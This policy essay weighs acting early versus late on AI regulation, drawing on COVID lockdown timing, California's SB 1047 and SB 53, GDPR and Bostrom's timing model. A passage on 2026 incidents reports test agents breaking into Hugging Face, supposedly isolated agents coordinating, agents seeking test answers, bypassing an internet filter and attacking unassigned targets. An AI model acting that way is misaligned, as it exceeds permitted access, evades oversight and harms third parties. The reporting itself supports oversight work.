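All four models also leave out politics. In them, the planner or regulator wants what is best for society, and nobody disputes the evidence. Real governments have to agree on what the evidence means, and the public has to accept the burden of measures against something that may not happen. Gans sets aside the worry that AI will concentrate economic and political power, and doubts that either laboratory tests or experience in the market could teach regulators much about it. The models give a government no way to tell when waiting has made its regulators too weak to act on what they learned.

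Other countries hardly appear in this research. Gan represents the rival by a fixed 12-month allowance, and leaves out how the rival would react to a pause or whether the laboratory would obey the rule. Gans notes that governments can learn from what happens abroad, which tempts each one to let others take the risk and leaves the world with less experience than it needs. The case for waiting also has a more basic problem. A firm gains from delay only if it can still build afterwards. Similarly, a country that holds back keeps its choice only over things that its own restraint controls. It can keep AI out of its schools or welfare offices for five years and still decide about them afterwards. But five years of restraint at home preserve no choice about a dangerous model that a developer in another country publishes for anyone to copy.

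## What being late costs and whether it can be repaired

In the two-period example, the case for acting early depended on *s*, the share of the harm that a late rule can no longer prevent. Nobody has measured *s* for transformative AI, but other emergencies, and AI itself in 2026, offer some evidence of what makes it large. A danger can grow while officials deliberate, a remedy can take years to build, and some remedies become impossible. A government that starts late may also need a harsher measure than if it had started earlier.

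### A week in March 2020

England's first wave of COVID-19 gives the clearest numbers on delay under fast growth. On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to keep their distance from one another and to stay at home if they or their household had symptoms. On 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that pace, infections more than triple in a week.

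*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) fitted a transmission model to England's records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with the measures on other dates. It put deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, at 48,600. It estimated that there would have been about 25,600 deaths if the country had locked down a week earlier (95 per cent range 15,900 to 38,400), and about 132,800 if it had locked down a week later. Keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, roughly a third of what starting a week earlier would have saved. While infections are multiplying, a government can't make up for a late start by keeping its measures in place longer.

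The UK Covid-19 Inquiry used this result in its November 2025 report. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the response "too little, too late" and estimates that there would have been approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England had the lockdown come a week sooner.

The figure is less secure than that makes it sound. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's executive summary overstated confidence in the number by saying that modelling "has established" it. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson that the modellers moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The Inquiry was describing a lockdown on 16 March with no voluntary measures before it, which would probably have saved fewer lives. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established"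 was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a much simpler method and got a larger number. They estimated that confirmed cases grew by about 21 per cent a day at first and 6 per cent a day under the voluntary measures, then shrank by about 4 per cent a day under lockdown. If the voluntary measures and the lockdown had both started a week earlier, they estimated, there would have been 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and the lockdown would have needed 35 days instead of 69 to bring daily cases down to the same level. They cite two other British estimates, of 28,000 and 30,000.

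This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because such estimates generally attribute the slowdown to official measures. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used dates of death and the usual time between infection and death to estimate when people who died had been infected. He concluded that fatal infections were probably falling before the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later than in Britain. If he is right, voluntary measures and people's own caution did more than the models suggest, and the legal order did less. Delay would still have led to more deaths. But some of the caution was probably a response to frightening news, and no government could have made people that cautious a week earlier by decree.

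Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier. But Britain approved a vaccine in December 2020, so at least some of the infections put off until then would never have happened. The estimates of the harm from delay also leave out what the restrictions cost. Wood puts this at roughly ten times the £30,000 per year of life saved that Britain usually accepts for a medicine.

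### Why AI capability is not an epidemic

Some measures of AI also grow exponentially. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks a system can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of cyber tasks AI systems complete 80% of the time has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be eight times as long after a year and 64 times as long after two.

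A year's delay won't necessarily make the harm eight times worse. Infections turned into deaths at a fairly steady rate, about one in a hundred at the start of England's first wave, so anyone who knew how fast infections were growing could work out how fast deaths would grow. There is no such ratio between the length of task an AI system can finish and the damage it does. The damage depends on whether someone uses the system to hurt people or it acts harmfully by itself, and the same skill may help defenders. The harm may also stay near zero through several doublings and then jump when a system can carry out a whole dangerous task without expert help. A year's delay might then do no harm or a great deal, depending on whether the jump falls within that year.

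Advice goes out of date in the same way. Ferguson told the Inquiry that on 11 February 2020 his group published its first estimate of how often infection killed people. The government's modelling committee reported estimates only after 1 March, partly because it reasonably wanted comparable figures from several independent groups. At the mid-March rate, the epidemic would double about five times in those 19 days. Officials who spend a year agreeing on what an AI test result means will be discussing a system three doublings behind the newest one.

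### How long governments take to build things

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a range of lead times. The government set up its testing body the fastest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by the end of 2023 the government had created the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

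Binding rules took far longer. The government proposed a new regulator for online harms in April 2019, then decided to give the job to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023. The government elected in 2024 promised a law on the most advanced AI, but Ritchie and colleagues were still waiting for it when they wrote, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill. The European Union set out its plans for AI in a white paper of February 2020. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that enforcement of the EU's Act still faces delays.

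International agreements are slower still. A House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that Britain hold a global summit on AI by the end of 2019. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in 2023 and produced a non-binding declaration that both the United States and China signed. A treaty with inspections is a much larger undertaking. In 1982, the United States and the Soviet Union opened their START talks on cutting long-range nuclear weapons, and they signed the first treaty in 1991.

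These dates reflect political will as much as difficulty. British ministers preferred a light touch for most of the period, so the lack of an AI law is little evidence of how fast Parliament could pass one. In March 2020 the government took seven days to go from advice to a legal order confining the whole country. But it couldn't produce the information it needed that quickly. The Inquiry found that limited testing and poor surveillance kept decision-makers from seeing how far the virus had spread. A frightened government can write a crude rule very quickly, but it can target that rule well only if it has already built the systems to collect the information.

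MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that advanced AI would make this worse. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions keep roughly their present speed. To illustrate, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and riskier. Whether AI will speed up research that much is contested. But any speedup that institutions don't match lengthens their lead times in practice, because more happens before they are ready.

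### Options that close

Being late is worst when the remedy no longer exists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that one day want to restrain AI development will still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has called for an international halt to advanced AI. In the scheme he has in mind, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and inspect one another. People could still use existing models.

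The scheme relies on the large number of chips needed to train a leading model, which may be 10,000 or 100,000. Once trained, the model can run on a single cluster of a few chips. If a government waits until a dangerous model exists, it may have to watch small sites everywhere instead of a modest number of large ones. Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken the scheme or make it impossible, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

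| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Developers or states find ways to deceive the monitoring | States lose track of existing chips; states lose track of new production | |
| The computing limit | | Developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail | Better methods cut the computing needed; a new kind of AI makes the limit obsolete |
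| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases or steals one; one that can run and copy itself gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats against violators lack force | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the main ones go to war | |

Most of the developments that Barnett thinks almost impossible to reverse are gains in knowledge or things people can copy. The files of a leading openly available model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to another country that no copy survived, because normal training leaves copies on many machines. So *s* may be high even for a model that its developer never released. Political change may be slow and bitter, but a later government can reverse a decision about inspections,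 and a friendlier government can replace a hostile one.

Better training methods cause the same problem more slowly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000 chips today. At the lower rate, the number would fall to about 400, few enough that somebody might hide them, in five years, or about the length of a full parliament. At the upper rate, it would take about 16 months, which might be only long enough to pass one law.

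Barnett concedes that nobody knows where any of these points of no return lies, and says governments should therefore act early. Like the asymmetry argument, this argument sets no limit on how early to act, because not knowing the threshold is a reason to act at any date. Barnett responds that his proposals impose little burden. Most would build capacity by finding out where chips are, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report what their systems can do, and talking to China. But others would restrict people now. He wants every new chip to report its location or stop working, and would limit direct chip purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres.

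His scheme also shows how keeping one option open may close another. Barnett wants chip production to stay in few hands, so that governments have fewer places to watch. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that whoever controls advanced AI will seize power, and would spread data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Both approaches are meant to avoid being late, but Barnett's might make a power grab harder to prevent, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's might require persuading more countries to join a halt.

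MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a different objection to preparing early, that governments could leave most problems to AI systems if these will soon be far more capable than people and do what people want. They agree that this is sometimes right, since there is little point in spending heavily now on a manual search for new drugs if AI will shortly do it much better. But some dangers arrive before the systems that could help with them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country and would then control the better systems that came later.

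They also describe opportunities that exist only early on. One is to set precedents. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, and may make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Another opportunity exists because officials are slow to learn and to be replaced. They need years to learn a subject, and presidents and chief executives serve terms of years, so whoever holds office when the crisis comes will probably hold it throughout.

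MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting case concerns bargains that depend on nobody knowing who will win. If the United States and China each thought they had a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, both would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent share, and they could agree now to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, which makes the promise hard to believe in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that such an agreement is possible "in principle at least", and that binding commitments between states are difficult at present. They think advanced AI may make treaties easier to enforce, but that could come too late for this bargain, which has to be binding before either country wins.

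### Harsher measures later

A late government may also have to do more damage to get the same result. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* says that a mandatory lockdown was already unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one. Earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary. Arnold and colleagues estimate that a one-week delay nearly doubled the lockdown's length.

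In the two-period example, if the government can repeal its rule freely, acting now is cheaper when late action would fail to prevent more than 50 per cent of the harm. If a late rule costs 20 instead of 10, that threshold falls modestly, to 40 per cent.

Barnett describes how the measures would escalate for AI. If states could not trust the monitoring of chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let rivals inspect them, which would also end harmless uses. If developers could train on many small sites, governments might lower the size above which computing clusters are monitored, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. If a dangerous system were copying itself from server to server, the options include shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Barnett cites a RAND study of such measures and doubts that even these would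 be enough.

In all of these cases the response is harsher because the problem is bigger. A separate worry is that fear and haste produce bad rules even when the problem is no bigger. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that an AI disaster could bring a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction. The Inquiry's findings give some support to the worry about haste. None of the four governments had a strategy for ending the lockdown when they began it, and confusion between advice and law made some rules practically impossible for the police to enforce. But the Inquiry rejected the claim that the lockdown itself was an overreaction.

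### The agent break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous agent had been inside part of its production systems. It did not know which model the agent used or who was running it, according to ElcomSoft, which makes computer-forensics software. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without being able to name a culprit, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

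According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were probably its own and moved to contain them. It said so publicly the next day. The agents had been taking an internal test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the refusals that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. ElcomSoft describes the agents as searching for the answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

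Anthropic, another leading developer, then disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Growth in AI capability played little part in the delay here. OpenAI took a week after the attack to identify its own agents, and several months passed between Anthropic's first incident and the disclosure. In both cases, the developers held the missing information. The FBI had a victim's report, which is of limited use when the intruder is a test running inside another company. Mandatory incident reporting, which Barnett recommends, would at least give officials a place to look.

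Where governments had built capacity, it did work, though a testing team can find a danger in time and still have no power over what happens next. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked simulated targets it had not been told to attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). The Institute published this on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

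Repair has been partial. OpenAI could contain the agents because it ran them, and each intrusion ended, but the weakness behind them was still there two months later. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI then stopped more of its work and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

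By early October, the break-ins had not led to the harsh and hasty rules that Thornhill fears. President Trump said that the only control AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. A federal consumer-protection agency was investigating the developers, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules. This is weak evidence about what a disaster would do, since the break-ins hurt few people and less than three months had passed. But it suggests that a shock can leave the law almost unchanged, so a government that counts on a crisis to make action possible may wait for a worse one.

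### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that governments are racing against a fast-moving danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". They argue that after a capability is invented, firms still have to build products around it, learn to trust them and reorganise their work, which they do slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. If AI spreads this way, people will see many of its effects while they are still small, and governments will have time to respond.

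In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, Narayanan and Kapoor think *E*, the date by which the technology has become hard to change, is far away. Figures on firms give this view some support. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the internet forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor chose unsuitable comparisons. It argues that AI is closer to social media or the smartphone than to the personal computer, and that surveys of adults leave out the businesses that use AI most heavily. The reply also points out that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. That is true, but such a change is easier to prepare for than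 a fast one.

If they are right, several reasons to fear being late no longer apply. Growth in what a system can do matters less when use grows slowly. A law that takes four years can still arrive in time to govern how hospitals or employers use AI, or to change unemployment insurance. Dependence on AI, one of the developments on Barnett's list, would build up slowly enough that voters could notice it. The bargain between the United States and China would no longer be urgent, because a technology that spreads over decades is unlikely to give one country everything.

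The argument is much weaker for harms that don't need wide adoption. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, with no customer involved. Someone who steals a dangerous model needs only a few chips to run it, and cheaper training methods will help a small group even if every large firm is still hesitating to adopt AI. Barnett thinks these developments are the hardest to reverse, and slow adoption by firms doesn't slow them. Slow adoption doesn't rule out a sudden accident either, so a rushed response is still a concern.

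For these cases, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. They would rather strengthen the systems that AI might be used to attack than try to keep AI in few hands, which they doubt anyone can do for long. Hugging Face did notice the intruder and warn people within days, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. But hospitals and water companies can't all be expected to do as well, and improving their defences takes years of spending. If transformative AI arrives in five years rather than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a government that has not started on this work will be late by their own standard.

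Their case also concerns future systems. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that it does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes or will soon cause, such as deepfakes, misinformation and job losses. Generative AI is already used widely enough for legislatures to study these effects directly, and waiting for it to spread further would teach them little more.

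## What acting early costs

In the two-period example, an early rule cost 10 a period and prevented all of the harm. With real rules, both the cost and the protection are less certain. A rule that fits the problem badly imposes costs without providing the protection people expect. The cost may also be far larger than what firms spend on compliance, because it includes the unnoticed loss of products that were never made. These points apply almost entirely to binding rules and restrictions on development.

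### Rules for the wrong machine

In the late 1980s American record companies feared digital audio tape because digital copies, and copies of those copies, sound as good as the original. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Makers of digital audio recorders had to build in a system that let people copy an original recording but not copy the copy, and had to pay royalties of 2 per cent on machines and 3 per cent on blank tapes and discs. In return, the record companies gave up the right to sue people for copying music at home. The Act covered only machines made mainly for recording music, so it left out computers.

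Digital tape never caught on with the public, and within a few years people were copying music with computers instead. In 1998 the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, a pocket player for the new MP3 format, for neither installing the copying system nor paying the royalty. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover the Rio, partly because the player took its music from a computer's hard drive. Napster, which let strangers copy one another's music collections over the internet, appeared the same year.

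Congress had examined the recorders on sale and written a bargain between the industries involved into law, but it was wrong about which machine would matter. The Act did little harm, since few people bought the recorders, but it gave the record companies hardly any protection against the copying they spent the next decade fighting.

The asymmetry argument ignores this risk by comparing *p* × *H* with *C*, as though an early rule were certain to work. If *f* is the chance that the rule will still fit the technology when the danger comes, acting early is worthwhile only when *p* × *f* × *H* is greater than *C*. Where the harm is a hundred times the cost, a rule that is certain to fit is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, but for a rule with one chance in four of fitting, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. This changes little for very large harms, but it counts against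 expensive rules that depend on technical details. Legislatures can't avoid such details when they define which AI systems a law covers. EU legislators, for instance, had to add provisions on general-purpose models partway through drafting the AI Act.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The best-documented example in AI is California's SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its final version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, at market prices for cloud computing. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster, such as mass casualties. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when smaller and more specialised models might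 be just as dangerous.

Model releases around that time supported part of his objection. On 12 September OpenAI had released o1-preview, and much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from using more computing on each answer. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and reported that its final training run cost about $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3 and scored close to o1. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill also counted only the computing used in training. The run cost about an eighteenth of the bill's threshold.

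Whether this made SB 1047 a misfit rule depends on the purpose of its threshold. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability would have failed within five months of the vote, but one meant to catch the newest and least understood models would still have worked, because the leading developers were spending more than ever. The bill would have let a state agency revise the computing figure from 2027, but it fixed the $100 million figure in law, adjusted only for inflation.

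Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a second bill by Wiener. Most of its duties took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
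| Firms with the heaviest duties | All developers of such models | Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Shutdown and audits | Developer must be able to shut the model down; yearly outside audits from 2026 | Neither |
| Incidents to report | Those that demonstrably raise the risk of a disaster, including some in which a model acts unasked; within 72 hours | Mainly those that kill or injure, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer; usually within 15 days |

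Waiting led to a law that fitted the technology better. SB 53 counts the computing used for reinforcement learning, which made o1 possible, and its revenue test doesn't go out of date when training becomes cheaper. The law also met much less resistance. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the first bill had been an international news story and the second was hardly controversial. He thought the delay had done little harm, because no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented.

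The quiet of 2025 is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because someone who put the chance of disaster at 3 per cent a year would also have expected a quiet year. California lost a year of experience by waiting, since legislators learned about drafting from the argument over SB 1047 but nothing about how audits or incident reports work in practice. The new law was also narrower. On a plain reading, it may not have obliged OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, whereas SB 1047 had a looser test that might have. The difference would have been small in that case, because OpenAI told the public the day after it identified its own agents as responsible. It could matter more with a developer that preferred to say nothing.

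### Benefits that nobody sees

The harms and benefits that a rule prevents can't be observed directly, but economists have estimated the lost benefits in a few cases outside AI.

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, Japan shut down its other nuclear reactors as a precaution and burned more imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, by more than a third in some regions. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimates the effect on health by comparing regions, whose prices rose by different amounts because they had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. An earlier version of the study estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held a little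 over a quarter of the population. Death certificates would not have listed electricity prices as a cause, so these deaths could be linked to the shutdown only through statistics. The earlier version concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident, though that depends on how one counts deaths from the evacuation.

Japan was withdrawing something that people already relied on, whereas restricting AI systems that don't yet exist would mean forgoing whatever those systems would have done. The restriction would not put anyone in a cold house, and nobody could use regional prices to work out the loss.

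The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a closer example of that kind of loss. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent afterwards.

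Janßen and her colleagues were more worried about the new apps that never appeared than about the existing apps that left the market. Developers of existing apps know what their apps earn, so a new cost mostly removes apps that few people use. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so a cost that deters new apps removes future successes along with the failures. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, Janßen and her colleagues estimated that the law would reduce the benefit people get from apps by 32 per cent in the long run.

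These figures are probably too high. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was clearing out its app store at the same time. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to keep up with recent versions of its software, and it was removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters afterwards and had been shrinking at a similar rate beforehand. The study that produced these figures had no comparison group, because the law applies to any firm that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is.

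A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and her colleagues doesn't have this problem. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Although the survey missed developers who had given up entirely, it suggests that the law prevented some useful products, perhaps far fewer than the store's figures imply. The study did not estimate the value of the privacy that people gained. It is also better evidence about heavy rules than about early ones, since by 2018 the industry had spent years building its business on personal data.

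Delays in approving medicines are an older example. In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees, which the Food and Drug Administration used to hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker decisions were worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. They got the first figure by converting economic gains into years of life, so it isn't a count of patients. The gain came largely from adding staff, and companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. Capacity can therefore shorten the delays a rule causes, as well as make late action more effective, and a government that adopts a licensing law before it has anyone to read the applications will cause longer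 delays.

The same agency is also famous for a delay that did good. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere. Americans could see what her refusal had prevented because other countries had approved the drug. A worldwide restriction on AI development would leave no country for comparison, so nobody would find out whether it had prevented a disaster or held back major benefits.

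### The cost of delay to people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines what people already alive would lose from a delay in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

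Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a chance *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

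Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful calculation is how long to delay it. In the model used by *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting, while safety research reduces the risk of the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research removes more risk than a year of ordinary deaths adds. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50 per cent, by which time it has fallen to about 19 per cent. The best wait is eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent, and zero when it starts at 5 per cent.

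The results depend so heavily on assumptions that have nothing to do with AI that a legislature could not base a law on them. With a 50 per cent risk and no progress in safety, the model recommends launching at once if people value distant years of life as much as near ones. If they discount the future by 3 per cent a year, it recommends never launching. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it again recommends launching at once.

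Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up greatly once researchers can study the actual system, and that this burst will last for months or perhaps a year or so. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before full use. Gan, using a different model, also found that a pause should start later if later AI models make research more productive. If they are right, a ban on development in the 2020s would use up public patience when each month of delay does the least for safety.

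The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reason to agree with him is that the calculation uses averages, so it treats a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years as equal to a certainty that 3 per cent do while everyone else is killed. Hardly anyone would accept the second option. Allowing for caution in the model lengthens the waits only modestly. The calculation also leaves out future generations, a larger omission, which Bostrom acknowledges. He showed in 2003 that if they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself imply any policy, since nobody can simply choose a launch date.

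He lists ways a pause might go wrong. It might exempt the military and so push development towards weapons, or harden into a permanent ban. If it comes too early, people may refuse another one when they need it. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends. Gan counted the same jump as a benefit, and nobody has evidence that would settle whether speed is dangerous in itself.

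### Large firms and open models

If a licence costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends half. Established firms can also help write the details of the rules. A rule adopted early takes effect before it is settled which firms will be large.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied how the GDPR affected more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, sites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent. They tended to keep the biggest, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising. A rule can therefore unintentionally help large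 firms, but the effect can also pass within months.

Developers of open models, whose files anyone can download, can't switch off the copies. Requiring them to be able to shut a model down, or holding them liable for what users do with it, may therefore amount to a ban on publishing. In response to this complaint, amendments to SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for the result.

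Ball says he took up AI policy partly to defend open models, because he fears that a few AI companies could become far too powerful. If many people can build and run capable systems, he argues, no company can dominate the rest. He also accepts that open models may prove a terrible idea, and says nobody knows enough yet to tell. A mistake in either direction could be hard to undo, because a published model can't be recalled and a market that settles around three companies may be nearly as hard to reopen.

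Rules can avoid much of the harm to small firms by exempting them, as SB 53 does with its revenue test. That works as long as the danger comes from big companies. If training keeps getting cheaper, governments will have to choose between regulating small developers and leaving dangerous models unregulated.

### Attention to harms already here

When thousands of people signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause on large AI experiments, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that it ignored harms AI was already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Legislators have limited time, and companies may prefer discussing a hypothetical superintelligence to discussing the terms they offer the people who label their data.

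There is little evidence that attention to catastrophic AI risk displaces attention to present harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments did not test how legislatures divide their time, but California's record suggests much the same. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes.

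Ball worries about the opposite distraction. SB 1047 originally created a state body to oversee the leading developers. He expected that once AI threatened the jobs of teachers, actors or therapists, their organisations would press this body to protect them, and it would lose sight of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. He points to laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental-health treatment, and calls them interest-group politics, though others would call them consumer protection. Either way, a regulator that starts work before the danger it is meant to address will have little to do, and others will want to use it for other purposes.

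### Ball's case for waiting

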